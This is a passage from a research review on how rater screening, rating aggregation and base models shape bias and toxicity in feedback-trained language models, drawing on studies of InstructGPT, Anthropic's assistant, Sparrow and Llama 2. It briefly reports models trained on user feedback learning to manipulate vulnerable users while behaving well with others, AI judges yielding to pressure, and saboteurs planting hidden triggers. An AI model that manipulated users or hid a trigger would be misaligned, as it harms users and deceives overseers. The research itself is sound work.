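Before feedback training, the OpenAI model's opinions were closer to those of poorer people than richer ones, and afterwards they were closer to those of richer people. Santurkar and colleagues found a similar shift towards educated, liberal and less religious people. But the model became a worse match for all four groups, and its match with the rich and the very liberal declined less. It often gave one answer a probability above 99%, whereas real groups are nearly always divided. AI21's model changed much less, so feedback training doesn't always shift a model's opinions this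 far.

The groups whose views OpenAI's models moved towards resemble the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published the data or identified the raters behind the models it sold. Some mismatches also arose before any rater was involved, since every model, including those with no feedback training, poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people.

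### Why the two studies favour different groups

Elle's reward models best matched the opinions of Southerners and people with less education, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched those of liberal, educated people. These results are compatible because the open reward models learned from raters other than OpenAI's contractors, and in some cases from AI labels. Elle's results look more like what Santurkar and colleagues found before feedback training, when models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Perhaps the reward models kept some of the opinions of the language models they were built from.

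The measure itself may also explain part of the difference. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives each answer 50% has a match of 0.9 with a group that splits 60 to 40, but only 0.6 with a group that splits 90 to 10. A model that splits evenly will therefore match the most divided group best. Elle's formula produces nearly even percentages when a reward model's scores for the possible answers are close together. Groups whose members disagree more would then look well represented without having influenced the model.

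This can't explain everything, since OpenAI's model was confident rather than undecided. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with the most common views in each political group and found that they were closest to those of liberals and moderates. Still, a developer who wants to know whether new raters have changed the opinions a model expresses should check both which answer it favours and how strongly.

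### Dialect in requests and replies

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested whether reward models judge replies equally well when the text is in African American English. They took 1,843 requests from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse reply, and used automatic rules to translate the requests and replies into the dialect. The rules changed the grammar, for example by leaving out "is", and then changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. Speakers of the dialect had helped check the rules in earlier work.

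All 17 reward models became less accurate at picking the better reply, by four percentage points on average, and the loss was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the request was rewritten as "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured the reply that gave a PIN. So someone who writes in African American English might get a chatbot whose safety training works less well, even if no rater disliked the dialect. The team found little African American English in the preference datasets, so recruiting raters who write in it might help more than removing prejudiced ones.

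Mire and colleagues also compared each reply's score with that of its translation into the dialect. Every model gave mainstream English higher scores, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 (researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large). Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Nine models gave the dialect higher scores, six gave it lower scores, and two showed no clear difference. Part of the large effect may come from awkward translations, since speakers had rated the pronunciation rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, though 4.7 for keeping the meaning. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because most were social media posts with no request attached.

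The reward models also favoured mainstream replies when the request was in African American English. This isn't obviously a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that didn't. A developer would need to ask these speakers which reply they want before deciding whether the reward model is wrong.

### Prejudice that raters rarely see

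A model may also judge people by their dialect even when the prompt doesn't mention race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and one beginning "I am so happy". They measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They called these associations covert stereotypes, as opposed to the overt ones found when the prompt names African Americans.

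The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what feedback does. The figures show how favourable the most strongly associated adjectives were, from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt, when the prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert, when the prompt only uses the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the overt stereotypes became much more favourable, with "brilliant" and "passionate" replacing "aggressive" and "lazy". The covert stereotypes showed no significant change, and the top adjectives for GPT-3.5 were still "lazy", "aggressive" and "dirty". The comparison was small enough that it could have missed a modest improvement. GPT-3.5 is also a later product than GPT-3, so the feedback may not be the only difference between them.

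The stereotypes affected decisions in invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written. The models tested convicted defendants who wrote in African American English 69% of the time, compared with 62% for those who wrote in standard English. Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar was not enough to explain this. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so these figures don't measure the assistants people use in 2026.

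Feedback might fail to correct bias against dialect speakers even if every rater were fair-minded. A rater can reject a reply that calls Black people lazy. But if a chatbot recommends a cleaning job to someone who writes in dialect, the reply looks reasonable on its own, and the rater doesn't see that the chatbot would have suggested a management job to someone who wrote the same thing in standard English. To catch the difference, raters would have to see both exchanges together, or the developer would have to test for it separately.

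### What a reward model brings with it

If a reward model's values can come from its starting model, two developers could use the same raters and get different results. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models get values this way in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They first compared ten existing reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. When scoring answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?", the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The language models showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models.

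They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Gemma and Llama, with identical preference pairs and settings. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and scored the words again. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. On another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000, and more data reduced the gap. Roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of the difference between Gemma and Llama but didn't close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen.

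This is good evidence that the starting model matters, because nothing else varied. But a preference for "success" over "friends" is not a prejudice, and few preference pairs address it directly. Christian and colleagues accept that human feedback works well for tone and for avoiding harmful content. Cruelty may be easier to train away than these broader values, at least when it is obvious enough for raters to notice.

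### Separating the raters from the starting model

A researcher could separate the two causes by training reward models from two starting models on the same pairs, once with labels from an open crowd and once with labels from selected raters. The numbers below are invented and show how much higher each reward model scores a kind reply than a mocking one.

| | Open crowd's labels | Selected raters' labels |
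|---|---|---|
| Starting model X | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Starting model Y | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Here, changing the raters adds 0.6 for any starting model, and changing the starting model adds 0.2 for any group of raters. If selected raters helped model X but not model Y, the benefit of selecting them would depend on the model. Christian and colleagues compared the rows of such a table but not the columns.

Even this experiment could miss a prejudice that X and Y had both picked up from the internet, since it wouldn't appear as a difference between them. The researcher should also compare the probabilities that the starting models give to the kind and mocking replies before any feedback. If both models already give the mocking replies a higher probability, and feedback from the selected raters only lowers it, then those raters are reducing a bias that was there before their feedback.

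A small group of excellent raters may not supply enough labels. RLHFlow contains 26,874 expert safety comparisons, and when Christian and colleagues trained on about that many pairs, a clear difference between Gemma and Llama remained. The number needed depends on what the labels are meant to change. For BlenderBot 3x, a reward model trained on fewer than 2,000 crowdworker labels matched one trained on all the user clicks. A developer could train on increasing numbers of selected raters' labels and see whether the gap between kind and mocking replies is still growing. If it has stopped growing while the model still favours some mockery, the developer may need different pairs or a different starting model rather than more of the same labels.

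## Training experiments that vary the raters or remove some of them

Researchers can find out what raters contribute by training the same model on different people's judgements and comparing the results. Ali and colleagues did this with women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters. They also trained the same models on one set of ratings combined in five different ways, so we can compare the effect of changing the raters with the effect of changing how their ratings are combined.

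### Rating replies about gender

To get replies that people would disagree about, the team took prompts about gender from existing test collections and gave them to an open model without safety filtering. They sometimes told the model to answer as a Republican voter, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the model accepted the premise and gave reasons for it.

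The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person read five replies and rated each one on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness (how well the reply takes account of the user's feelings). This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, with about three people rating each reply.

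These people needed an approval rate above 95% on Prolific, and the team removed about a quarter of those it recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving every question the same answer. This screening would catch careless people but not attentive ones who enjoy sexist jokes.

Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the replies. They judged 21% of the replies they found emotionally aware to be toxic, and 34% to be stereotyped. These ratings are compatible, since a reply can comfort a woman after a bad day at work and then suggest that management doesn't suit women.

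The 18% gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings is a difference in odds, so if 50% of women called a reply toxic, we would expect about 45% of men to. Raters' race and politics made no clear difference to their toxicity ratings. In Sap and colleagues' study, however, political views predicted quite well how offensive participants found anti-Black posts. This experiment's prompts were about gender, which may explain the contrast.

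### Changing the people

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven "uncensored" open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When comparing groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference is statistically significant but small, equivalent to changing one reply in every 29 from completely toxic to completely harmless.

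The team compared models trained on the ratings of different political and racial groups, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether or not each reply was emotionally aware. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware replies by about five percentage points, as did training on white people's ratings rather than Black people's. But GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may be closer to those of white raters, in which case a model that learned what Black raters value would score lower without necessarily being less considerate. Two experts checked 50 replies and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but a check that small can't rule out a bias of five points.

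### Changing how the ratings count

The table shows how much the models' toxicity fell after training under each rule for combining the ratings. The label counts are estimates from the survey's totals, because Ali and colleagues don't report the size of each training set.

| Rule | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
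| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Use only replies on which everyone agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) notes that majority vote is standard when developers train reward models, so this result could matter beyond one experiment.

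The amount of data explains only some of the results in the table. Unanimous replies were scarce, which is probably the main reason training on them achieved so little. But averaging leaves one label per reply, just as majority vote does, and it worked almost as well as keeping every label.

Majority vote may have done badly because there were so few raters, and might have done better with a panel of 20. If three people rate a reply 2, 3 and 5, the vote is tied, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. With two or three raters and five possible answers, ties must have been common. In a tie like this, majority vote amounts to picking one person's rating, and the two rules produced nearly the same result.

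Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal which developers should preserve. The success of averaging suggests something slightly different, since an average doesn't record who disagreed. If two people are neutral about whether a reply is toxic (3) and a third strongly agrees that it is (5), the most common rating is 3 but the average rounds to 4, so one person's strong objection still counts. This helps when the person in the minority has noticed an insult that the others missed. It does harm when that person enjoys the insult, because ratings of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, and a reply that most people found toxic becomes neutral. The result therefore applies to checked, mostly well-meaning raters, and we shouldn't expect averaging to do as well in a crowd with many trolls.

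Reducing the five-point scale to a yes-or-no answer cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. Training on ratings of emotional awareness alone still lowered toxicity by about 0.146, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on asking raters about toxicity. When the team trained on both kinds of rating together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, lowered it by only 0.020.

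These results don't show that the choice of aggregation rule generally matters more than the choice of raters. Women's and men's ratings differed only modestly, so swapping one group for the other was a small change. In Sap and colleagues' study, racist beliefs predicted people's ratings of anti-Black posts far better than gender did, so two pools with very different attitudes might have produced a gap much larger than 0.035. The models were also weak by current standards. Before this training, two of the seven did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

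### Removing trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Meta's companion study to BlenderBot 3, tested how trolls affect training and whether software can find and remove them. The researchers simulated the trolls in the SafetyMix benchmark, so they always knew which labels were wrong.

The researchers started with messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe. In each run they divided 200 messages among simulated users, about ten messages each. Half the users were honest and half were trolls of a single type. Depending on the run, the trolls reversed 80% of their labels, labelled carelessly, marked everything safe, or submitted only subtle insults and marked them safe. The researchers trained a small classifier on all these labels and tested it on 1,000 new messages with correct labels. They measured error so that guessing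 would score 50%, even though most messages were safe.

To remove individual bad labels, the researchers split the messages into several parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the left-out part, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. Then they discarded any message whose label disagreed with its prediction. To remove whole users, they counted how often each user disagreed with the predictions and discarded everything from users who disagreed too often. A combined method removed the worst users first, then the suspicious messages from the remaining users.

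| | Honest users only | Trolls who reverse labels | Careless users | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who supply only unsafe text, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| Remove messages | 5% | 19% | 8% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 28% |
| Remove every wrong label | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

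The combined method cut the error from 31% to 12% when trolls reversed labels. It works because a run of strange labels from the same person is probably not a mistake, though a single one may be. Removing whole users discarded too much, since even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. The combined method did slightly worse when everybody was honest, because it discarded some good labels.

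But every removal method made matters worse when the trolls supplied only unsafe text marked safe. Suppose the honest users submit 100 messages, ten of them unsafe and correctly labelled, and the trolls submit 100 unsafe messages marked safe. Unsafe text then carries the wrong label ten times as often as the right one. A classifier trained on this mixture learns to treat unsafe text as safe. Its predictions then conflict with the honest users' correct labels for unsafe messages, so the removal step throws those labels out.

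The figures for removing individual messages support this explanation. Only 29% of the messages this method discarded came from trolls, and it caught just 12% of the trolls' messages. The result of removing whole users is harder to explain, because that method discarded only trolls' messages, about 63% of them, yet the error rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem may be the combination of subtle insults and unbalanced data, since none of those insults had a correct label.

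A different kind of experiment suggests that insults are useful training data if they carry the right label. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, on internet comments. Models that learned from both toxic and non-toxic comments, with a score for each, produced fewer toxic outputs than models that only imitated the non-toxic ones. A developer who removes every nasty reply from the data also removes the evidence that people dislike such replies. The experiment filtered texts rather than people, but the same could apply to raters.

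Trolls who leave their insults unlabelled are fairly common in practice. Ju and colleagues examined messages from BlenderBot 3's users, who hadn't labelled what they wrote, so every insult counted as safe by default. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring the messages with a safety classifier that they had already trained on other data. Again, considering a user's other messages identified bad messages better than judging each one alone.

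The SafetyMix researchers trained a classifier, not a chatbot, and their messages had labels that they treated as correct. A preference pair often has no agreed answer, so disagreeing with a prediction is weaker evidence that a rater is a troll.

### Choices that people don't remember

Removing trolls assumes that the remaining raters have stable opinions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a trick adapted from psychology. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Four times, Wu showed each person the reply they had just rejected, said they had chosen it and asked them to explain why. They didn't object in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

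One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply for its accuracy, although it claimed that Lucifer was a planet.

In about 35% of cases, the explanation still matched the reply the person had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice remained, and the result doesn't mean that 91% of recorded preferences are worthless. Explanations clearly defended the swapped reply in 21% of cases, and most of the rest were vague remarks such as "Good response. I like it". In ordinary preference work, nobody swaps the replies. Many pairs in this dataset are also so alike that people have little reason to remember which one they preferred. Someone who had rejected a racist reply would probably notice if the page showed it as their choice, though Wu didn't test that.

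AI judges were unreliable in a different way. When Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the reply they had in fact rejected, nine of them almost always corrected the error. But when Wu named their choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time, among the 13 with usable results. Developers who replace inconsistent people with an AI judge therefore have to be careful about how they ask the question.

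### How many wrong labels a reward model can take

Wu also reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of labels were wrong. The gap halved at 33% for a model with two billion parameters. Reversing 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

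The Bradley-Terry formula predicts something similar. If raters prefer one reply over another 95% of the time, their scores should ideally differ by 2.9 points. Reversing 16% of labels at random reduces the preferred reply's share of wins to 81% and the gap to 1.4 points. The better reply still scores higher, so accuracy barely changes, but training on the scores favours it less strongly.

To see whether this matters, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick the best. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and with half the labels reversed they didn't improve at all. Yet the reward models trained on reversed labels scored their own picks higher when they had more replies to choose from. Wu didn't train a chatbot, where the effect could be larger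 or smaller.

These errors were spread evenly over every subject, whereas prejudiced raters would concentrate theirs on certain subjects. Suppose 1% of a dataset concerns people who stammer, and raters pick the mocking reply in all of those pairs. Even if the reward model learns to prefer the mocking reply in every such pair, its accuracy on the whole dataset can fall by at most one percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook. A saboteur who planted a hidden trigger, as Casper and colleagues feared, could go unnoticed for the same reason.

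Raters can also reinforce a prejudice that they don't share, because a recorded preference doesn't include the rater's reason. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee found in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that when a model's sexist replies were also its better-written ones, choosing replies for their quality made sexism more common.

### When a small group gets different treatment

In the invented crowd that judged replies about a stammer, everyone's choices went into one score, so a few prejudiced raters would have had little effect. But a chatbot that learns from its users can respond to each one differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise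 and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Such behaviour is hard to find by testing. If a developer recruits 50 testers at random from a population like this, there is a 36% chance that none of them is vulnerable, and testers who are not vulnerable would report that the chatbot behaves well.

Something similar could happen with prejudice. If a few users make their contempt for immigrants obvious and reward replies that express it, a model might learn to disparage immigrants only when talking to those users. Williams and Carroll didn't test this, and their users were simulated, so their result doesn't show how often it happens. But it does suggest that developers shouldn't dismiss hostile users merely because they are few. If developers paid selected raters to judge these conversations, the hostile users would no longer control the reward, provided that the sample included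 enough of their conversations.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments trains the same model separately on the choices of an open crowd and those of a pool screened for prejudice, with both groups judging the same replies. A brief search found no other study that does. For BlenderBot 3x, Meta's researchers compared users' clicks with crowdworkers' labels, but the two groups judged partly different messages. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes training models on about 20,000 choices by 400 simulated users, with and without a filter. The tests covered general knowledge, mathematics and scores from a reward model, so they reveal little about cruelty.

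The experiment would not be especially difficult. Researchers could let anyone sign up, have everyone judge the same pairs, and hide test items among them, such as polite racist remarks and harmless posts in African American English. They would then train copies of one model on different subsets of those labels.

| Labels used for training | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Everyone's | How the open crowd performs |
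| Those of people who passed the hidden test | How the screened pool performs |
| Those of a random group of the same size | Whether any change comes from having fewer labels |
| Everyone's, combined by a different rule | Whether changing the rule works as well as screening |

The random group is needed because screening reduces the amount of data. In SafetyMix, even perfectly removing the trolls' wrong labels left an error of 8%, compared with 4% when all the users were honest, because there were fewer messages to learn from. Researchers should also repeat the training several times from at least two starting models, since runs could differ by chance.

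People from the groups the replies are about should judge the finished models, without knowing which model wrote each reply. These judges should not be the people who supplied the training labels, because a model naturally scores well with the raters it was trained on. They should also count needless refusals, because refusing every question about Islam doesn't make a model fairer to Muslims.

If mockery is rare, the test must be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% of replies to 1%, the judges would need to read about 2,300 replies from each model. A university could afford the training labels. Ali and colleagues paid participants about $6,000 to judge 5,475 replies on five questions each, or roughly $1.10 per reply. At that rate, 20,000 such judgements would cost about $22,000.

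People in a paid study know that someone will examine their answers, so they may behave better than they would alone with a chatbot. A company with its own chatbot could test this by showing the same pairs to ordinary users during their conversations and comparing their choices with those of the paid participants.

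## How developers have screened their raters, and what followed

Developers have screened raters for years without running that comparison. Each published account describes one pool of raters and the model it helped train, so we can learn what the developer tested applicants for but rarely what difference the tests made. OpenAI gave one of the fullest early accounts, for InstructGPT.

### InstructGPT's four tests

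OpenAI found candidates through Upwork and Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues explain that it wanted people who could spot harmful replies and who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Candidates first marked which prompts and replies could arouse strong negative feelings, then ranked replies to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Next, candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, because it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. OpenAI looked for 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and used its own judgement.

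So OpenAI selected mainly for agreement with its researchers. The first test probably turned away some prejudiced candidates, since Sap and colleagues found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. But candidates had to judge whether a text was sensitive, not whether it was acceptable, so someone who enjoys racist jokes and knows that they are racist could pass.

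The cutoff for rankings was also demanding. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a typical researcher might have missed the cutoff on a similar task.

About 40 people passed the screening. Nineteen of them answered an anonymous survey, and of those, 17 had a university degree and none was 65 or older. The nationality figures that Casper and colleagues cite come from this survey, and the percentages imply that "roughly half" the pool refers to eight people.

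OpenAI also hired raters from the same companies without giving them the screening test, and had them judge the finished models. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. This suggests that on ordinary requests InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. The comparison is weak evidence about cruelty, because contractors marked only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as sensitive. Even if the unscreened raters had tolerated more insults, these overall figures might not have shown it.

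OpenAI's instructions to its raters may have mattered more than the tests it used to select them. It chose people for their ability to notice offensive content, but while they were producing the training data, it told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order only for the final evaluations. A rater who followed the training instructions could therefore recognize a joke as demeaning and still prefer it to a polite refusal if the user had asked for it.

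The finished model, InstructGPT, behaved much as we would expect from those instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text, and more toxic when the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language. The least toxic version had learned only from the raters' example answers, before any training on their preferences. But its answers were the least popular, and the team thought it might have been writing very short or broken text.

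The lack of improvement on stereotype tests is harder to interpret, partly because of how the team measured bias. One test, Winogender, includes a sentence in which a mechanic calls to say that "he" has completed a repair, and the same sentence with "she". If p is the model's probability for the first sentence as a share of the two, the score is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that finds both sentences equally likely scores 1, which counts as unbiased. A model that favours either "he" or "she" by nine to one scores 0.47. Santurkar and colleagues found that feedback training can make a model much more certain of its answers, which lowers the score even if the model relies no more on stereotypes. InstructGPT scored as more biased when the prompt asked it to be respectful, and the team saw no clear pattern in the bias.

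None of these results isolates the effect of screening. InstructGPT differed from GPT-3 in its example answers, its preference data and its reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's instructions and customers influenced all three. The unscreened raters produced no training data, so nobody knows what a model would have learned from them. OpenAI cautioned that its way of choosing raters did not guarantee a model aligned with the preferences of any broader group.

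### Anthropic's good writers

Anthropic tested its raters much less. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with a chatbot would also be good judges of its replies, so they spot-checked the crowdworkers' writing rather than their choices. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, where the team invited workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. They had tried the site's general and international workforce, but spot checks suggested the quality was considerably lower.

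The team then looked at the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who supplied about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. But the crowd was so small that, if those proportions held throughout the project, each of the 20 supplied on average about 4% of the data, or some 6,500 of the 162,000 comparisons. One worker's opinion of immigrants could have decided many of the comparisons that mentioned immigrants.

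Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. We would expect this if many of the disagreements were random slips, because training averages out random slips but not a shared prejudice.

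Bai and colleagues tested for such prejudice, with mixed results. The reward model gave significantly lower scores to chatbot replies that an outside dataset had labelled harmful. The team also scored sentences such as "The CEO was a lady" for 76 occupations, and swapping a male word for a female one changed the scores no more than swapping one male word for another. After RLHF, the language model wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but still more positively about some than others.

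The reward models' judgments depended heavily on which question the crowdworkers answered. A reward model trained mainly on choices of the more helpful reply did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful one, and a model trained mainly on choices of the less harmful reply did equally badly at picking the more helpful one. The same workforce made both kinds of choice, so Anthropic could have recruited kinder people and still trained a harmful model if it had asked them only which reply was more helpful.

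### Sparrow's separate rules

DeepMind gave its raters narrower questions. Its researchers wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, including bans on stereotypes and threats (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). A rater received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it did. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies. They took a tutorial and comprehension checks, which test whether people understand the task, not what they think of other groups.

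To test whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In half of them, raters tried to make a chatbot break a specific rule, and in the other half they tried to make it break a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged all the conversations. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.37 when they judged whether the chatbot had broken the general rule. It rose to 0.53 when they were asked about specific harms and a conversation was counted as harmful if the chatbot had broken any of the specific rules.

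The specific judgements also made better training data. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier trained to check each rule separately scored the rule-breaking one higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only to recognise harm in general. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. DeepMind achieved this by changing the question it asked raters, which is probably cheaper than recruiting new ones. But specific rules can miss harms that nobody has listed. Of 566 conversations in which raters were free to look for any harm, at least 19 contained a harm that no rule covered.

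Sparrow learned to follow its rules fairly well, breaking the targeted rule in only 8% of the conversations designed to make it do so. Yet it relied on stereotypes more after reinforcement learning than before. Glaese and colleagues used a score that runs from −1, for a model that always contradicts the stereotype, to 1, for a model that always confirms it. On Winogender the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10, so the share of stereotyped answers rose from 53% to 55%. On BBQ questions where the right answer was "I don't know", the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. It increased in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for disability, age and physical appearance.

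Much of the BBQ increase seems to have come from Sparrow guessing when it should have said that it didn't know. Raters may have encouraged this by preferring replies that answered the question, as Arena's visitors did. A rule against stereotypes can't easily prevent this bias because, as with prejudice against a dialect, the pattern may not show in a single conversation. For example, a chatbot that named only men as great scientists wouldn't break the rule in any one conversation.

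### Llama 2's entrance exam

Meta gave applicants four tests to select raters for Llama 2, an openly released model, according to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

| Test | Needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part and an average score of 4 on the others |
| 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
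| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| Written answers to at least six of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

The first and last tests measure skill, while the other two mostly measure agreement with Meta. Meta also gave raters written safety guidelines. When comparing replies for safety, raters picked the better one and labelled each as safe or unsafe. Meta then left out every pair in which a rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, reasoning that people would also prefer safer replies.

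Discarding pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one keeps a model from learning from raters who knowingly reward cruelty. It also removes the best evidence of how often raters did so. The published breakdown covers only the remaining pairs. The rater preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one in 18% of them, both replies were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. A rater who considered a racist joke safe could still prefer it to a kinder reply, and that pair would stay in the data.

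On a test about 13 demographic groups, the largest Llama 2 model produced toxic text in 17% to 33% of its outputs before this training, depending on the group. Afterward, it produced none for 12 of the groups and 0.16% for the other. It also wrote about four ethnic groups more evenly. On a scale of tone from −1 to 1, the gap between the most and least positively described groups shrank from 0.24 to 0.11. In the smallest model, that gap shrank only from 0.16 to 0.15, although the model had learned partly from the largest model's best replies. This fits the evidence that feedback can affect one starting model more than another.

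Meta's raters also wrote example answers, and Meta used other safety measures too, so we can't attribute these improvements to the entrance exam. Touvron and colleagues noticed that model performance could differ markedly depending on which company or platform supplied the example answers. They give no figures, but this is the paper's most relevant evidence that it matters who does the work.

### What a selected pool costs

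None of the four developers describes a test aimed directly at applicants' attitudes towards other groups.

| Pool | What got people in | What they learned about harm |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mainly agreement with researchers, plus writing | Put helpfulness first when labelling training data |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Mainly writing | Decide for yourself |
| Sparrow | Understanding of the task | Judge one written rule at a time |
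| Llama 2 | Writing and agreement with Meta | Follow the company's guidelines |

OpenAI and Meta both screened raters for agreement with their researchers, perhaps because agreement is easy to measure, but this can exclude people who know something the researchers don't. Suppose an applicant takes Meta's 31-question test and agrees with the company on each question with probability 0.9. The chance of passing is 81%. Now suppose an equally capable applicant speaks African American English, and Meta's team has misjudged replies in that dialect on four of the questions. This applicant answers those four correctly but is marked wrong, and can pass only by agreeing with Meta on all the other 27. The chance of that is 6%.

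The developer may then miss the loss, because it judges the finished model by the same standards. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety evaluations used content standards likely to favour Llama 2's chatbot over its competitors. A model could do well on such an evaluation because its raters and evaluators overlooked the same insults.

Small pools make this worse. OpenAI kept its team of contractors at about 40 so that researchers could talk to them often. If a group makes up 1% of the population, there is a 67% chance that a random sample of 40 people includes nobody from it. Even if one of the 40 is deaf, that person won't see most of the replies about deafness, because most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one labeller each. If the work were shared equally, the deaf contractor would judge about one such reply in 40.

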